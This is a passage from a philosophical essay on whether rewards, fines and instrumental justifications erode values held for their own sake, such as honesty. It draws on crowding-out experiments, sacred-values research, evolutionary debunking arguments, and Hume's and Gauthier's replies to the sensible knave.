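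These results suggest that money can weaken an interest, but the paid participants may only have been annoyed that the money had stopped. Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett made that explanation less likely in 1973. They picked 51 nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some of them a certificate with a gold star and a ribbon for drawing, gave others the same certificate as a surprise, and gave the rest nothing. A week or two later they put out the pens during ordinary play, with no certificates on offer. Children who had drawn for a promised certificate spent about 9 per cent of their time drawing, compared with 17 per cent for those who had received nothing and 18 per cent for those who had received the surprise. Since both rewarded groups had got a certificate once and not again, the drop came from drawing in order to get one.

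These children had lost part of a terminal value, if enjoying an activity for itself counts as one. We can't tell from the average whether each child lost about half of his interest or half of the children lost all of it. Drawing had not become a means for them either, since it could no longer get them anything. To find a conversion, the researchers would have had to offer certificates again and look for children who drew only for a certificate.

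In 1999 Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined the results of 128 experiments. Rewards for taking part in an activity reduced the time people later spent on it by 0.40 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, about two-thirds of unrewarded people spend more time on the activity than the average rewarded person. Rewards for finishing the activity reduced the time by 0.36, and rewards for doing it well by 0.28, while praise increased it by 0.33. When researchers asked people how interesting they found the activity, rewards for taking part or finishing lowered their ratings by less than 0.2. Some people may therefore have stopped because they now thought of the activity as paid work, rather than because they enjoyed it less.

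In a 1994 review, Judy Cameron and David Pierce concluded that rewards did minimal damage to intrinsic motivation. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, call that review seriously flawed, partly because it averaged results from dull and interesting tasks, even though people can't lose interest in a task that never interested them. Cameron, Banko and Pierce (2001), in *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, responded with a new analysis that separated the two kinds of task. On interesting tasks, they too found harm from tangible rewards that were promised in advance and only loosely related to how well people did, but none from rewards for doing well. On dull tasks, rewards made people more willing to continue. The two sides therefore agree about the nursery-school certificate, but disagree about prizes for good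 work and how much teachers should worry about the effects of rewards.

People sometimes cite a larger review in defence of rewards. In 2014 Christopher Cerasoli, Jessica Nicklin and Michael Ford combined 183 studies with more than 200,000 participants, and found that people who were more interested in a task did it better whether or not they also had an incentive. Interest mattered less when the incentive depended directly on performance. This is good evidence that the two motives can exist together, so the trader's bonus need not drive out her honesty. But we can learn little about c from it, because a review of how well people work under incentives can't show how they would behave once the incentives were removed.

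Drawing and puzzles are also a long way from honesty. A child who tires of felt-tip pens lets nobody down.

### The day-care fine

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied an obligation to other people. They observed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four, and the contract did not say what would happen if parents came late. When they did, a teacher had to wait with the child. After four weeks, six centres, chosen at random, began to fine parents who came more than ten minutes late. The fine was 10 shekels per child, or just under three dollars, at a time when a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. At the start of the seventeenth week, the six centres dropped the fine without explanation. The following averages come from the weekly counts for each centre.

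| Late arrivals per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 (no fine yet) | Weeks 5–16 (fine in six centres) | Weeks 17–20 (fine dropped) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. The well-known explanation is that parents had thought of the teacher as a generous person whose patience they should not abuse, and that the fine turned her waiting into a service they could buy. *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, a project by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues to replicate the study, calls this explanation intuitively powerful. On this account, parents still treated her waiting as a commodity after the fine ended, but now it was free.

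Even if this is right, the parents may not have lost a terminal value. They might have cared as much as ever about not exploiting generous people, but stopped thinking of the teacher as generous. Coming on time would then have been a constitutive end, something they did as a way of being considerate, and after the fine it no longer seemed considerate.

Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation in which consideration plays no part. At first, parents did not know what would happen if they were late too often. For all they knew, the manager might refuse to keep their child. When she introduced a small fine, they concluded that she would do nothing worse, and they still believed this after she withdrew it. On this account, their punctuality was instrumental from the beginning, and only their beliefs changed. The researchers say their data cannot rule out either explanation.

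A related experiment slightly favours the first explanation. Gneezy and Rustichini paid everyone 60 shekels to attend and answer 50 questions from an IQ test. Participants who were offered an extra tenth of a shekel for each correct answer did worse than those offered nothing extra. The participants had no manager to fear, so the offer apparently changed how they saw the request. They may have cared less about obliging the experimenter, or just found the sum insulting.

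*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005), a follow-up, recorded each family's lateness separately. Lateness again rose under a fine, and this time it rose significantly further after the fine was removed. The increase was greatest among families who had often been late before. This fits better with the fine mainly affecting parents whose restraint, whether from manners or fear, was already weak than with it mainly corrupting the most scrupulous parents.

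Fines can also have the opposite effect, as they did over a year in a French city that began fining late parents. The city had involved parents in designing the scheme and justified the fine by the trouble that lateness caused the staff, not by its cost. The fine also rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the city could exclude a child as a last resort. Those parents had both a stronger incentive and a clearer reminder of why punctuality mattered, so their case doesn't show which of the two explanations is right either.

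### Defending a moral aim by its benefits

An institution can attach an outside purpose to a moral aim through the reasons it gives, without paying anyone. American universities had a strong incentive to do this with racial diversity. Early supporters of integration and affirmative action appealed to dignity and justice. But from the *Bakke* case of 1978 until 2023, when the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions, the argument that succeeded at the Court was that a diverse student body improves everyone's education. Universities that believed in racial justice as a principle therefore gained by presenting it as a benefit. This reversed the incentive at the town meeting, where traders gained by presenting business interests as principles.

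In *How university diversity rationales inform student preferences and outcomes* (2021), Starck, Sinclair and Shelton examined the websites of 188 universities and found that 56 per cent relied more on such instrumental reasons and 34 per cent more on moral ones. In one of their experiments, 179 White and 171 Black Americans imagined applying to universities that gave different reasons for valuing diversity. White participants felt more positive about the university that gave instrumental reasons (3.78 on average) than about the one that appealed to justice (3.35). Black participants preferred the university that gave moral reasons (3.98 to 3.78). White participants seemed to prefer instrumental reasons partly because they expected to learn more and feel more at home at a university that gave them.

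Starck and colleagues also compared the websites with graduation rates. At universities that used little moral language, each extra point of instrumental language on a four-point scale was associated with a graduation rate about 2.7 percentage points lower for Black students, although this estimate fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. They found no clear relationship at universities that used more moral language. The researchers suggest that instrumental language reflects a culture that pays less attention to racial disadvantage, and they don't think that a web page itself makes students drop out.

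None of this shows that anyone's values changed, because the participants only read a statement and said whether they liked it. Those who preferred the instrumental version may already have valued diversity as a means, or not valued it at all. *Support for Diversity and the Racial Status Quo*, a later series of studies, found that White participants preferred instrumental statements because these fitted their existing values and seemed better for White Americans. In Stanford's *Common diversity argument linked to beliefs that maintain inequality*, Starck recommends that institutions use both the instrumental and the moral argument, since some people do not respond to the moral one.

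If people value diversity only for its benefits, their support should weaken when it brings none. Kauff, Schmid and Christ (2020) tested this in *When good for business is not good enough*. In a preliminary study, psychology students who believed that mixed groups work better thought less of economics students after a joint task went badly. The researchers then had 109 Germans take part in what they believed was group work, and told some of them that their group of Germans and immigrants had done worse than all-German groups. In three more experiments, they compared people who had read that diversity is useful with people who had read that it is just. Across the four experiments, they found some evidence, but no robust evidence, that failure weakened support based on usefulness more than support based on justice. Either the people who supported diversity for its usefulness had other reasons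 as well, or one bad result did not change their minds about its benefits.

The best evidence that instrumental talk can weaken a moral commitment comes from studies of protected or "sacred" values, which people refuse to trade for money or other ordinary goods. In *Instrumental Use Erodes Sacred Values*, Ruttan and Nordgren (2021) report seven studies, with 2,785 participants, in which people held values such as patriotism and environmental protection less sacred after seeing others use them for their own advantage. Ruttan (2021), in a blog post with the same title, describes an "Earth Day" greeting from NASCAR, the American stock-car racing organisation. People who read it respected the day less than people who read a similar greeting from a conservation group. In another study, people who had read that many organisations were running environmental campaigns for profit were less willing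 to donate to an environmental cause.

In these studies, participants' commitment to the environment weakened without anyone paying or fining them. That is a step towards conversion, but the studies don't show that participants came to value the environment only for what it brings them. A value can become less sacred and remain terminal. Someone who becomes willing to trade a forest for a hospital may still value the forest for its own sake.

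Ruttan suggests in *The Psychological Cost of Companies Sounding Ethical for Money*, an interview with the organisation Ethical Systems, that a company's values would not weaken in this way if it visibly gave something up for them. Her example is the clothing firm Patagonia, which has urged customers to repair its jackets instead of buying new ones. Giving no reason for a commitment may also help. Oriane Georgeac, who studies how companies talk about diversity, told Time that a bare statement of commitment put people off much less than the business case did, and did at least as well as an appeal to fairness. Perhaps people hear any justification as a sign that the commitment depends on it.

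### Reasoning honesty down to a means

The trader's grandson grew up believing that cheating is shameful. Suppose he becomes a fundraiser for a hospital and finds that donors give more when he exaggerates. He asks why lying is wrong, decides that it is wrong only because it usually hurts people, and starts inventing patients to attract donations. One reader who answered Ngo gave a similar example of someone who decides that honesty is merely a means and overrides a conscience he has had since childhood.

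Whether his values have changed depends on what they were before. If he was always willing to tell a harmless lie for a good cause but never had occasion to, he has corrected a mistake about what he values, like the person who only thought she valued biodiversity for itself. But if he used to be ashamed of even harmless lies, honesty was a terminal value for him, and his reasoning may have turned it into a means.

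The conversion may be incomplete. If he still feels uneasy as he writes the letters, perhaps he has changed only his opinion about honesty, and still values it for itself but less than he values the hospital. One could test this by offering him a true letter that would raise exactly as much money as the false one for the same effort and risk. If he prefers the true letter, he still values honesty for itself to some extent, and if he is indifferent, he now values it only as a means.

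The grandson might also have corrected a mistake about honesty, rather than a mistake about himself. A miser who stops loving his coins and goes back to spending them has converted a terminal value into an instrumental one, and most people would say he has corrected a mistake. If honesty is worth no more than its results, the grandson has done the same. A single change can therefore be both a conversion and a correction. But talking himself out of valuing honesty for its own sake doesn't prove that he was right to do so. Discovering that his family's honesty began as a way to keep customers wouldn't prove it either, without further argument.

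In any case, even if honesty matters only for its results, it doesn't follow that the grandson may lie whenever he expects good results. Mill accepted something close to that premise but still preferred a love of virtue to case-by-case calculation. If Mill was right, the grandson's own premise gives him a reason to keep honesty as a terminal value. He could reply that he calculates better than most people, but people who calculate badly believe this too, so his confidence doesn't show that he is right.

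The timing is also suspicious, since he reached his conclusion just as lying became useful. He could check himself by imagining that another charity had deceived him in the same way, for an equally good cause. If he would resent it, his conclusion is probably an excuse for his own lies rather than a general truth about honesty.

### Offers that harden a value

Other people would refuse even to begin the grandson's calculation. In Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues' *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), participants reacted with outrage to proposals that put a price on sacred values. In one story, a hospital director had to choose between spending a million dollars on a transplant to save a young boy and spending it on the hospital's other needs. Participants condemned a director who spent it on the other needs, and thought better of one who saved the boy at once than of one who deliberated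 for a long time first. But when the choice was between the lives of two children, they admired a director who took his time. Merely thinking about a taboo trade-off also made people more eager to act to reaffirm the value, which Tetlock and colleagues call moral cleansing.

These reactions show people defending a value against a price, and they don't suggest that the value became a means. But condemning an imaginary hospital director requires no sacrifice. Tetlock (2003) points out that resources are scarce, so even the things people call priceless end up with an implicit price. A hospital that tried to save every patient at any cost would soon run out of money. Some researchers concluded that sacred values are only "pseudosacred", and that people will find a way to compromise once the stakes are high enough.

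Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested this on people with a great deal at stake in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*. They surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, about half of whom supported Hamas or its smaller ally Islamic Jihad. All of them opposed the compromises in question. The researchers classed participants as moral absolutists if they rejected any such compromise no matter how much their people would gain. This group included 46 per cent of the settlers, 54 per cent of the students and about four-fifths of the refugees.

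Each participant considered one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In one survey of settlers, the basic version had Israel give up 99 per cent of the West Bank and take in no refugees. A second added a billion dollars a year from the United States for a hundred years. In a third, the Palestinians also gave up their claim to a right of return, which was sacred to them. This concession was largely symbolic, because no refugees would return to Israel under the basic deal anyway.

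The extra material benefit reduced anger and support for violent opposition among people who were not absolutists, as an economist would expect, but increased both among absolutists. The symbolic concession softened absolutists' reactions, though it did not make them more confident that the deal would work. It cut the odds of intense support for violence by three-quarters among absolutist settlers, and roughly halved the odds that absolutist refugees would feel joy at news of a suicide attack. Leaders said similar things in interviews in 2006. Ghazi Hamad of Hamas wanted Israel to apologise for what Palestinians suffered in 1948 before any talks about the right of return, and Isaac Ben Israel, a retired Israeli general, said Israel could deal with Hamas once it recognised Israel's right to exist as a Jewish state.

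So for the absolutists, the money did not crowd out a terminal value, and it doesn't seem to have worked even as an added motive. They were probably not just holding out for a better price, since they responded to a concession with almost no practical benefit. The money did give the others a motive to accept the deal, but they may have valued the land or the right of return for its own sake as much as before and only begun to weigh it against something else. However, nobody received any money, and the surveys cannot show what years of real payments would do.

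Research like this had led Ruttan to expect that people would defend a sacred value when they saw someone exploit it, and she was surprised to find her own commitments fading instead. Ruttan and Nordgren explain the difference by how much anger each situation provokes. An offer of money to give up a value is an obvious insult, and people rally against it. A company that praises the value to sell something asks nobody to give anything up, so people are less outraged and gradually get used to seeing the value treated as useful. If that is right, a bribe to give short weight might leave the trader more attached to honesty than before, while a poster from the traders' guild saying that honesty pays could weaken that attachment.

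## Whether a useful origin undermines a value held for its own sake

Suppose the trader's grandson finds her first account book and reads in the margin that honest weighing brings customers back. His parents raised him to think that cheating is shameful, and he now knows how the family came to think so. He wonders whether he should care less about honesty, or care about it only when it pays.

The note helps explain why he values honesty, but his reason for giving full weight is that giving less would cheat the customer. Explanations and reasons often differ in this way. A woman may have learned her multiplication tables out of fear of a teacher's cane, but that fear doesn't affect whether seven times eight is fifty-six.

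### When origins matter

Someone who rejects an idea merely because of where it came from commits the genetic fallacy. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (2021), on the Blog of the APA, gives the example of smoking bans, which the Nazis introduced in Germany. The bans' origin does not affect the evidence that smoking is harmful.

A value's origin matters more when a person has little other support for the value. Suppose a guild's masters teach their apprentices that it is shameful to discuss wages, and the apprentices later find minutes showing that the masters adopted the rule to keep pay down. The apprentices had relied on the masters' word, and they now know that the masters would have called such talk shameful whether or not it was. They should look for other support for the rule, and may find none. The grandson's case is different because honest weighing was useful to both seller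 and customer, and he can see for himself how short weight harms a customer.

People may also hold a value partly because of what they believe about its history. *How genealogies can affect the space of reasons* (Queloz, 2018) quotes the philosopher Bernard Williams, who thought history could count against liberal values to the extent that people defend them as products of the spread of reason. Similarly, if the grandson is proud of honesty partly because he believes his grandmother never thought of profit, the note removes that reason for his pride.

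Queloz adds that a practice can outlive the conditions that made it useful. A village might still think it shameful to leave a window dark at night, long after street lamps have replaced the candles that once guided travellers. The villagers can keep lighting candles because they love the sight, but they can no longer justify the practice by saying that it helps travellers. Honest weighing can still be justified by its usefulness, because it helps anyone who buys by weight.

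So the note alone gives the grandson little reason to hold honesty less firmly. A more ambitious argument starts from the history of moral judgement as a whole. If it works, he can't use his other moral beliefs to settle his doubts about honesty, because they have the same kind of history.

### Joyce's belief pills

In *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), the philosopher Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo. Someone who discovers that he once swallowed such a pill should put the belief on "the dubious list" (quoted in Sinclair, *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*). He has learned that he would believe Napoleon lost whether or not it was true, which doesn't show that the belief is false. Joyce thinks natural selection gave people their moral beliefs in much the same way.

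*The Evolutionary Argument for Nihilism* (2022), a set of lecture notes on Joyce, describes his history in two stages. People first evolved to help their relatives. Selection favours such help when

rB > C,

where B is the benefit to the relative, C is the cost to the helper and r is how closely they are related. For full siblings r is 1/2, so help that costs 1 must bring a brother more than 2. People then evolved to help others who were likely to return the favour, and to resent those who took without giving.

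Joyce considers what might have motivated this help. People knew nothing about genes, so they can't have wanted to spread them. They may have simply wanted to help, but tiredness and competing desires can easily defeat such a wish. He concludes that selection disposed people to believe that they must help, regardless of what they want. Unlike a desire, a belief can be false, so Joyce's argument threatens the grandson's belief that he ought to be honest, but not a mere fondness for honesty.

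With its main assumption spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. People evolved to make moral judgements because such judgements improved their ancestors' reproductive fitness.
2. The judgements would have improved fitness even if they had not been true.
3. So people would have evolved to make these judgements whether or not they were true.
4. If someone would make a judgement whether or not it was true, the judgement is unjustified.
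5. So people's moral judgements are unjustified.

*Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* raises empirical and theoretical doubts about whether morality evolved by natural selection in the way the first premise requires. Even if it did, Sinclair points out, an inherited capacity for moral judgement doesn't explain any particular judgement; the grandson, for example, inherited no opinions about scales. Joyce answers by imagining a second pill, which makes people form beliefs about Napoleon while random events determine which ones. He thinks these beliefs would be just as dubious. But this comparison assumes that upbringing, trade and centuries of argument are as unconnected with moral truth as random events are, and evolutionary history alone can't show that.

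The best reply to the second premise is that a single fact can make an act both advantageous and right. People who rely on one another's word suffer when someone deceives them. That suffering makes deceit wrong, and it also helps explain why honest groups did well. Deceit would have been acceptable only if it had done no such harm, and in that case honesty would not have brought the same advantage. The lecture notes call this the third-factor response.

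This reply assumes that harmful deceit is wrong, which is the sort of belief in dispute. Sinclair defends a similar assumption about torture by pointing out that Joyce has the burden of showing that people's judgements would stay the same if the moral truth were different. One possible case in which they would change is enough to block that step. But the reply won't reassure anyone who has started to doubt. Someone who thinks that strangers deserve less than relatives could likewise argue that being a stranger makes a person both less profitable to help and less deserving of it.

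Joyce supports the fourth premise with the example of John, who is paranoid about Sally and would believe that she was out to get him whatever she did. John's belief is certainly unjustified, but the premise is too strong. Someone who reads the time from a normally reliable clock is justified in believing it, even if the clock stopped an hour ago and he would have believed the same thing at any time since. Sinclair adds that people are justified in believing that the sun will rise tomorrow, though tomorrow's sunrise plays no part in causing their belief.

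Still, someone who believes the sun will rise tomorrow can cite many past sunrises as evidence. Joyce can ask for a comparable account of how anyone finds out that deceit is wrong, and this request is harder to answer than the argument from pills. He has since returned to the unreliability of moral intuitions in *Morality: From Error to Fiction*. Jaquet's *Some Concerns about Richard Joyce's Morality* (2025) argues in reply that Joyce's grounds for distrusting them don't withstand scrutiny.

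### Street's dilemma for moral realists

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, makes a related argument against realism about value, which she defines as the view that some things are good or right independently of anyone's desires, feelings or judgements about what matters. She starts from the premise that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. Almost everywhere, people think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. If humans had evolved more like lions, whose males often kill cubs that aren't their own, they would presumably have a different morality.

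Realists must then explain how this influence is related to moral truth. If they say the two are unrelated, then people are, in Street's comparison, like sailors who set out for Bermuda but let the wind and tides steer, and who could arrive only by luck. If realists say that selection favoured ancestors who could perceive moral truths, they are offering a scientific explanation, and Street thinks a simpler one is better. Ancestors who felt they ought to care for their children did so, and therefore left more descendants, whether or not the feeling was correct. The simpler explanation also accounts for people's tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group, which many now consider a mistake.

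Realists can grant that selection shaped people's values and answer that people have since corrected them by reflection. Street replies that people can judge one value only by means of others, so if selection had distorted nearly all of them, reflection would rely mostly on distorted values. This reply is powerful if nearly all values are distorted, but the third-factor response gives realists a way to deny that they are. If survival and cooperation are good, then selection pushed people roughly towards the truth by making them care about both, and nobody had to perceive any moral facts. Realists would still have to assume that survival and cooperation are good, and Street would ask what entitles them to assume it.

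Other realists defend the claim that selection favoured people who grasped moral truths. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to this claim fail. The claim is most plausible if moral facts are natural facts, such as facts about what injures people, which our ancestors had good reason to notice. Street thinks realists would still have to explain how selection could have led people to the correct view of which natural facts are the moral ones.

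Joyce's argument threatens everyone's moral judgements, while Street's threatens realism, a theory about what makes them true. Street rejects realism and holds that value depends on the attitudes of creatures who value things, so she can keep most of the values that selection encouraged. She also says that any thorough causal explanation of people's values would raise her dilemma, whether or not it was Darwinian. A commercial history of honesty could therefore raise it just as an evolutionary one could.

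Neither argument singles out honesty. If Joyce is right, the grandson has no more justification for thinking that his customers' interests matter than for thinking that he shouldn't cheat them. To undermine one norm, a critic has to show that its history is worse than that of the norms people use to judge it. Scarfone (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and the Folk/Theoretical Distinction*, tries to clarify which judgements evolutionary influence might undermine. The guild's rule about wages is easy to undermine, because the apprentices can criticise it by standards of fairness that the masters didn't invent for their own benefit. The same is true of favouring one's own group, because it conflicts with much else that people believe after reflection, and selection would have encouraged it whether or not it was justified.

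### Why truthfulness has to be more than useful

In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Williams uses a story about origins to support a value. Queloz reconstructs the argument in *Williams's Pragmatic Genealogy and Self-Effacing Functionality* (2018). Williams imagines a small society that has a language but no writing. Its members are in different places at different times, so each sees things the others need to know, and they do better if they pool their information. This requires them to take care over what they believe, which Williams calls accuracy, and to pass it on honestly, which he calls sincerity. He intends the story as a simplified model, not a description of prehistory.

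A person's sincerity mostly benefits other people. Suppose the society has ten members, and each day a different one searches for food. A member who finds some and reports it gets 2 units, and so does everyone else. One who keeps quiet gets 5, and the others get nothing. If all ten are truthful, each gets 2 a day. If all ten keep quiet, each averages 0.5. But someone who keeps quiet while the rest are truthful averages 2.3, so each member has a reason to keep quiet as long as nobody finds out. Members who are truthful only when it benefits them will ruin the arrangement for everyone, including themselves. Williams concludes that they have to treat truthfulness as worth having for its own sake, and be "bloody-minded rather than benefit-minded" about it.

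Queloz calls this self-effacing functionality. A useful practice has it if people keep the practice up from motives that don't depend on its being useful in each case, the practice would fail without such motives, and that need helps explain why people have them. Eating sweet fruit doesn't qualify. People eat it because they like it, and they may have evolved to like it because it nourished their ancestors, but if they stopped liking it they could still eat it for their health.

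Truthfulness might not qualify everywhere either. Queloz allows that a society could in principle reward it so consistently that people no longer needed to value it for itself. But a town that fines traders for short weight depends on inspectors who report what they find. It can pay others to check the inspectors, but it can't keep adding checkers forever, so it will probably have to trust somebody eventually to tell the truth unchecked.

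### Whether the value survives the story

Colin McGinn objected that Williams's story shows only that truthfulness is useful, and that it amounts to utilitarianism in disguise. The charge was awkward for Williams because he had criticised utilitarians, such as Mill, who recommend a love of honesty for the sake of its good effects. Williams argued that they cannot hold their position once they think about it, because they must regard honesty as good in itself in their daily dealings but as good only for its results when they reflect.

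A utilitarian could reply that she needs only to love honesty for its own sake, and that loving something is not a belief about why it is good. But she would still think that her love was justified only by its effects, and this belief might weaken it when the effects were bad.

Queloz argues that Williams avoids the contradiction because he never says that truthfulness is *only* useful. Truthfulness is good in itself, and it is useful for people to value it that way. A mother may likewise learn that children do best when their parents love them for their own sake. She can know this and still love her son for his own sake.

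Suppose that on his own last afternoon in the shop, the grandson could cheat a stranger unnoticed. If he had adopted Williams's story as his reason for honesty, he might cheat, because one short bag of flour won't damage the town's trust. But he already had a reason, which was that short weight would cheat the customer, and the story doesn't show that this reason is bad. He can therefore learn why communities need honesty and remain honest, as long as he doesn't replace his old reason with the new explanation.

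An account of why people came to value truthfulness can't give someone a reason to be truthful if they never had one. Queloz accepts that it wouldn't move a committed deceiver, and thinks it can only strengthen the confidence of people who are already inclined to be truthful. Psychologists would have to test whether it does. In Ruttan and Nordgren's studies, people held a value less sacred after seeing others exploit it, but learning why a community needs honesty is different from watching a company profit by praising it.

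Williams also makes the bolder claim that a thing is an intrinsic good if human beings need, for basic purposes, to treat it as one and can make sense of doing so. To make sense of it, they must be able to connect it with their emotions and with other things they value, as the ancient Greeks connected truthfulness with honour and shame. If both conditions hold, he thinks there is nothing more to its "really" being an intrinsic good.

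A realist will object that this standard is too easy to meet. A city under siege might need its soldiers to revere the king for his own sake, and they might connect their reverence with loyalty and gratitude, even if the king is a fool. Williams could answer that revering kings is not a basic human need. He could add that the soldiers' reverence would probably fade if they learned why the city had encouraged it, while the grandson can know how honesty came to be valued and still object to cheating a stranger.

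### The miser and the honest person

Mill thought that the miser and the lover of virtue both came to want a means for its own sake through association. If he was right, that process can't explain why only one of them is mistaken.

Williams's conditions suggest a difference between the miser's love of money and the trader's honesty. Money works well among people who want it only for what it buys, and would work worse if everyone loved coins for themselves, because nobody would want to part with them. Honesty works worse among people who are honest only when it benefits them. So the miser's conversion interferes with what money is for, while the trader's makes her honesty more useful to others, and he can't defend his attachment the way she can defend hers. Coins could still be good in themselves, since Williams says his conditions are sufficient for something to be an intrinsic good, not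 that they are necessary.

A realist can say that the miser is wrong about coins, which are bits of metal and not worth loving once nobody is going to spend them. Honest dealing respects the customer's right to decide what to buy without being misled, and a realist can say that this is good whatever first drew the trader to it. The trader may even have discovered what honesty is worth through her twenty years behind the counter. Street would ask how the realist knows that honesty has this worth and coins don't. Until the realist can answer, she may be right about the miser and the trader but can't show it.

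A subjectivist thinks that what is good for people to pursue depends on their own attitudes. On the simplest version, which resembles Hobbes's, whatever a person wants is good, so neither the miser nor the trader is mistaken. Street describes a version that allows for mistakes. On this version, a person's judgement about what she has reason to do is correct if she would still make it after bringing all her values into balance. A miser who also wants a warm house and his daughter's company, and has neither because he won't spend anything, is probably wrong by this standard. The trader's honesty fits well with her affection for her customers and her dislike of being cheated herself. But a subjectivist has to accept that a miser who cared about nothing except coins would be making no mistake, and that a swindler whose other values all favoured fraud would have no reason to reform.

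Mill holds that money has become part of the miser's happiness, so he can't criticise the miser by denying this. He can say that the miser and his neighbours would have been happier if the miser had never grown so attached to money, and that the trader and his neighbours would have been less happy without the trader's attachment to honesty. This judgment depends on the effects of each attachment, which can vary. A miser who lives contentedly on very little and leaves his gold to a hospital may do more good than a scrupulously honest man who tells a murderer where his intended victim is hiding. Mill could still advise parents to encourage honesty and discourage avarice, since they can't know which unusual situations their children will face, and honest people usually do their neighbours more good than misers do.

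## What difference it makes whether a moral commitment is held for its own sake

In his advice to parents, Mill assumes that people who love honesty behave differently from people who merely find it useful. Their behavior differs only when cheating would benefit them, so it matters how often that happens and how much they would gain.

### How much a terminal value adds

Suppose the trader can gain 30 by cheating a customer on one large order. Word will get round, and she will lose custom worth 10 in every later period. Let δ be the chance, at the end of each period, that her business will continue for another. The custom she would lose is worth 10δ on average in the next period, 10δ² in the one after, and so on, which adds up to

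10δ/(1 − δ).

If she values honesty only for its results, she stays honest when this loss is at least 30, which requires δ to be at least 0.75. When δ is 0.75, she can expect three more periods of trade on average, which together are worth as much as the fraud.

Now suppose she also values honesty for its own sake, so that cheating would be as bad for her as losing 20. The lost custom then has to make up only the remaining 10, and she stays honest whenever δ is at least 0.5. If honesty is worth 30 or more to her, she refuses to cheat at any δ, even on her last afternoon, when δ is 0.

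| Terminal value of honesty | She stays honest if δ is at least |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.50 |
| 25 | 0.33 |
| 30 or more | 0 |

A terminal value has a weight, and it need not be absolute. A trader who values honesty at 20 would still cheat the stranger on her last afternoon for 30, though not for 15. Someone who values it at 30 would need further reasons to resist a fraud worth 100. Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, warns against confusing a commitment to something for its own sake with one that overrides all others, because "strength is not the same as structure". He points out that if only overriding commitments counted, nobody could be committed in this way to both a spouse and a child, since the two can conflict.

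### The sensible knave

The calculation assumes that customers always find out. Suppose they find out with probability q, and that δ is 0.9, so that the trader's future custom is worth 90. If she values honesty only for its results, she stays honest when 90q is at least 30, which means q must be at least one in three. If she also values honesty for its own sake, at 20, she stays honest when q is at least one in nine.

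In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume describes a "sensible knave" who agrees that honesty is generally the best policy but knows that one fraud won't bring down society. He keeps the rule when doing so benefits him and breaks it when he can do so safely. Hume had strengthened the knave's position by admitting that a single just act may do harm, and that society benefits because people follow the general rule. The knave can accept all this and still ask why he should follow the rule when he would gain by breaking it.

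Hume concedes that it would be hard to find an answer that satisfied such a man. If the thought of treachery doesn't repel him, he has already lost a strong motive for virtue. Hume still argues that honest people enjoy peace of mind, and that they see knaves who meant to cheat in moderation give in to one temptation too many and lose everyone's trust. Even a knave whom nobody ever suspects, he adds, has traded his good opinion of himself for "worthless toys and gewgaws".

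The warning about temptation works against knaves who overrate their own cunning. A man who thinks he has a one in ten chance of being caught expects to lose 9 for a gain of 30. If the chance is really four in ten, his expected loss is 36, and he would have done better to be honest. But a knave who judges risks accurately can ignore the warning.

The sensible knave can also ignore the appeal to peace of mind, because dishonesty doesn't trouble him. *Justice, Happiness, and the Sensible Knave* (2013) reads Hume's reply as an argument from pleasure, based on the enjoyment and security of a modest, cultivated life. It concludes that the argument fails and that Hume knew this, but offered it because it is generally true and benefits society.

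So honesty's results alone don't give the knave a reason to be honest every time, and the inner rewards Hume describes come mainly to people who already care about honesty. But someone might want to become such a person. Hume imagines a man who could design his own character, and thinks the man would do well to choose benevolence, which is pleasant to feel, pleasant to remember and good for his reputation. Hume thinks people who fail in their duty to others often wish they were more generous, but don't feel generous.

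### Whether a useful disposition makes honest acts rational

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to give the knave a better answer in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Suppose the trader and a miller can each do the other a favour that leaves the giver worse off by 2 and the receiver better off by 5. If both promise the favour and keep the promise, each gains 3. If only one keeps it, that one loses 2 and the other gains 5. If both break it, neither gains anything. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by breaking the promise, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both keep it than if both break it.

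If the miller can tell that the trader would break her word, he won't deal with her, and she gets nothing. If he can tell that she keeps agreements with people who keep theirs, they can each gain 3. As MacIntosh explains in *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier concludes that it is rational to acquire a disposition to act morally towards others who have it, and then to act on it. On his view, the trader should keep her promise even when she could profit by breaking it. Gauthier says that a person with this disposition cannot take advantage of the knave's exceptions and is right to think that doing so would be irrational.

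Like the trust game, this argument depends on how well people can read one another. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, notes that the trader would do better if she only seemed trustworthy. Gauthier had answered that people are too translucent to keep up the pretence. He later gave up that answer and suggested that the benefits of promising sincerely would outweigh the drawbacks. Parfit asks what those benefits could be if the trader could get away with insincerity.

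Parfit's main objection is that a disposition can be worth having even though some of the acts it produces are irrational. He imagines two people on a desert island, one of whom keeps threatening to set off a bomb to make the other his slave. The victim can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats and letting the bomber see this. The victim succeeds, but one day the bomber, in a lapse, threatens to kill them both unless he gets a coconut. On Gauthier's original view, it would be rational for the victim to refuse and die.

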